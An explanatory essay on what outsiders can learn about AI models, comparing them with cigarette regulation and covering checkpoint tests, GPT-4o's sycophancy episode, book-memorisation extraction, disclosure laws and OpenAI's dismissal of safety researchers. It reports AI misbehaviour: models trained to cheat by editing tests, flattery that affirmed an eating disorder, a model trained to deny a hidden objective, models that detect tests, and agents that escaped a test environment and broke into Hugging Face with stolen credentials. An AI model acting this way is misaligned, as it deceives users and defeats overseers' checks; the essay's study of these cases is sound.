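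Across four versions and 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow with training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. This comparison is a useful control because those gaps should have grown too if later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose training they knew about. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

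The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and on some tasks the increase was weak or uncertain. Fine-tuning could have changed the copies in ways the researchers did not intend. None of the versions had received safety training, so the 87 percent is not an estimate of how often the o3 that customers used would break a promise. An outsider could try the method on any model with downloadable weights, but would need the developer's saved versions to learn when in training the tendency appeared.

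## Released AI models: what users can test and what developers keep

The tests on o3 relied on saved versions of the model that only OpenAI had. Most outsiders have much less access. What they can learn about a released model depends on the form in which the developer released it and on how much the developer chooses, or is required, to explain.

### From the chat window to the developer's files

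| Access | What an outsider can do | What usually stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Send messages and read the replies | Nearly everything else, including control over when the model changes |
| Paid connection for programmers | Send thousands of prompts automatically and adjust a few settings | The weights and the training data |
| Downloadable weights | Keep, measure, alter and retrain a copy | The training data, the earlier versions and the reasons for the design |
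| Weights, data and training code | Trace behaviour back to the data and, with enough computers, repeat the training | Internal discussions of what to build and why |

A hosted chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so its users can only do black-box testing. Its replies depend on the weights and on a system prompt, a set of instructions the developer places before each conversation. The developer can change either one at any time, so two people who test a chatbot a week apart may be testing different products under the same name.

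A chemist who doubts an old cigarette measurement can look for an unopened pack to test again, but a developer can also withdraw a hosted model after outsiders have tested it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet between August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). By 29 November, before they had published anything, Anthropic no longer offered that model in its chat service.

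An open-weight model is more like a cigarette, because anyone can download it, store it and take it apart. But developers rarely disclose how they made it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. A Swiss public consortium did release a model's weights, data and training code, so full release is possible, at least for a publicly funded project.

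The models that outsiders can examine internally are usually not the strongest. On a capability index from 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by a little over four months. That gap is short enough for open models to be useful in studying how flattery arises in general, but they don't help someone who wants to know why a particular closed model flatters its users.

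### Where a model is unlike a cigarette

Querying a model costs little and does not use it up, so a researcher can rerun one prompt thousands of times with small changes. Users can also ask a model why it did something. The reply may be a useful lead, but it is model output, not a record of what the developer decided. Developers can also train a model to answer falsely, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a hidden objective and trained it to deny having one.

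In other ways, models are harder to study than cigarettes. People smoke a cigarette in a fairly small number of ways, whereas a chatbot's users might type almost anything. The same prompt can also produce different replies, so one striking conversation proves little about how often the behaviour occurs. A chemist can compare an unknown substance with a sample of pure nicotine, but the billions of numbers in a weights file have no labels, and researchers have no equivalent reference sample for a behaviour such as flattery.

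A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, since some AI models can apparently distinguish tests from ordinary use. Barclay cigarettes also gave misleading results on the smoking machine, but they did so without detecting that they were being tested.

For questions about purpose, the most important difference between cigarettes and AI models is that a model may behave in ways nobody chose. Someone at a cigarette factory has to decide how much burley goes into a blend. An AI developer chooses the data and a way of scoring answers, and training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. The model may pick up high-scoring habits that surprise everyone at the company.

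### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article that cites Bloomberg.

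OpenAI gave a fuller account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday would therefore have tested three different products. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle.

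Users thus established the behaviour within days using only a chat window, but they had no comparable way to find the cause. New training examples, a different way of scoring answers, a new system prompt or a change to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could all have made the model more flattering. OpenAI's first statement did little to explain the cause. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second.

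In the second account, OpenAI said it combines several reward signals to score GPT-4o's answers during training. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give them 4 and 9. If w is the weight on the thumbs, the combined scores are:

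frank = 8(1 − w) + 4w

flattering = 6(1 − w) + 9w

| Weight on users' thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The flattering answer wins once w, the weight on the thumbs ratings, exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29 percent. At 20 percent the ratings would have seemed harmless, and a second small change could then have put the flattering answer ahead. This fits OpenAI's report that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

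OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company was best placed to give one, but it is unproven. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The company could have tested it by retraining the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, much as Philip Morris made Marlboro Lights without added ammonia. OpenAI described no such experiment in its account, and outsiders had neither the data nor the earlier weights they needed to run one.

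### Did OpenAI want a flattering chatbot?

A reward signal can cause flattery without anyone wanting it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company began withdrawing the update within four days of starting to release it. Both suggest that flattery on this scale was an accident.

However, the account also shows that OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but none of the tests a model had to pass before launch checked for it. Some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the other test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

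That suggests OpenAI might have foreseen the problem, which is a weaker claim than saying it intended the problem. The FDA treated foreseeable effects and actual purpose as separate ways to prove what cigarette makers intended, and the distinction is useful here too. OpenAI clearly wanted people to like ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean anyone there chose flattery as the way to achieve it.

This judgment of the reward signal could change if internal messages showed that staff had noticed flattery kept people using ChatGPT and had left it in for that reason. The public has only OpenAI's own account, though the company's admission that it overruled its testers makes that account somewhat more credible.

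### Recovering text from the training data

Outsiders can sometimes prove without the developer's help that a model was trained on a particular text. They give the model the start of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this with 200 books and 14 models. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers supplied 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50:

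p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if each correct token had a 90 percent probability, the probability p of producing all fifty would be only about 0.5 percent, because 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. A model is very unlikely to assign such high probabilities to fifty consecutive tokens of a novel unless it has memorised them.

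A researcher who has a model's weights can calculate the probability of a particular reply in a single pass through the model. Someone who can only read the model's replies would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing, at least once, a reply that has a 0.1 percent probability.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given just the first few words of *Harry Potter*'s first chapter, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

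Hosted models are harder to test because developers add safeguards against copying. Ahmed and colleagues still recovered parts of the same book from four of them, nearly word for word:

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures come from one run per model, with settings that differed between models, so they cannot be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and its 4 percent may reflect its safeguards more than what its weights contain. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright and recovered 10 percent or less in most experiments.

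A long match is therefore strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that it was absent. The 200 books Cooper tested came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used, yet the researchers could extract little of most of them. The method also requires already having the text, just as the chemists looking for WS-3 needed a known sample of it.

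A match also doesn't show how or why the developer got the text. A famous novel may reach a model through a pirated collection, a licensed copy or thousands of quotations online. The developer may have chosen it for its prose or collected it along with everything else. Still, a match alone can matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two American copyright cases remarked that the writers who sued had presented no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

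Outsiders can recover far more about a process when they can repeat it exactly. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which computers use for digital signatures, based on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation. The best available explanation was that an employee had made the seeds from a joke phrase. They were "just timestamps", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that a standard random number generator, started from the clock in 1997 or 1998, reproduces the published seeds exactly. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, few enough for a computer to try them all, and an exact match on a 160-bit number leaves no real doubt. Valsorda confirmed the result by rewriting the procedure,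 though nobody yet knows why it yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. The method also almost rules out a deliberate weakness, because choosing a convenient start time would have given the agency too few options to plant one. Training an AI model is rarely this repeatable. An outsider would need the same data in the same order, the same code and the same random choices, and small rounding differences between computers could still change the weights. There are also too many possible training runs to search.

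### What developers have to disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish some information that testing a model can't reveal. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. California has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 2026.

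A summary of training data can show that a developer used books or scraped websites, but usually not whether a given book was included or what effect it had. The 1994 American list of cigarette additives had a similar weakness, because it named substances without linking them to brands. California also requires developers to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. That sounds closer to disclosing design intent, but a company can answer in general terms.

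Voluntary disclosure is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data. The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model, so readers may not be able to tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

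The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall probably exaggerates the change because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. Some of the decline still seems real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

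Developers that released their models' weights, so that anyone could examine them, did not reliably explain how they had made the models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 on the index, below the average for all companies on it.

### Why developers keep the rest

Security is a good reason to keep some things secret, particularly model weights, because a developer cannot recall a copied weights file or prevent its misuse. Precise details of safeguards could also help people get around them. Security seems a weaker reason to withhold a list of training sources.

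The trade-secret argument that cigarette companies used to defeat Massachusetts's brand lists may be stronger for AI training data and methods than it was for cigarettes. Cigarette companies could already work out much of a competitor's recipe in their own laboratories, which weakened their case against publishing recipes. An AI company cannot learn how a competitor filtered its training text or balanced its reward signals just by questioning the competitor's model.

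Companies probably also keep their training data sources secret to avoid lawsuits. Books3 became a focus of copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one case brought by authors for $1.5 billion. A developer that names its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. The other reasons may still hold, but outsiders should not assume a company is silent only to protect its methods.

IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. The example applies imperfectly to the makers of popular chatbots, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses. Companies that do so scored consistently higher on the index, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

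### The dismissals at OpenAI

Cigarette company employees were one of the main sources of information about nicotine, and AI company employees know things about their models that no test would reveal. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how vulnerable such employees can be, although the public still can't tell which side was right.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

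OpenAI said its own investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons for the dismissals.

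The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms as they then stood, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still "being developed in real time". Each also described a separate case:

- Korbak was told verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
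- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and said the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

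The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive email, and Korbak agrees that he was in close contact with METR. Much of the disagreement is about whether this broke the rules and whether OpenAI had other motives. Each side has an obvious interest in its own version, and OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published.

The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever side is right. Employees who don't know why the three were dismissed can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators are safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that Korbak and colleagues wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. The three researchers deny leaking anything to the press, including a story about a supposed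 new design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

The public would find it hard to check an insider's claim about a design like that. When Jeffrey Wigand told the FDA about high-nicotine tobacco, a librarian could look for the patent. Nobody files a public record of a training run, so checking a claim about one usually requires company documents or an auditor with enough access to see them. According to the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to give evaluators less access.
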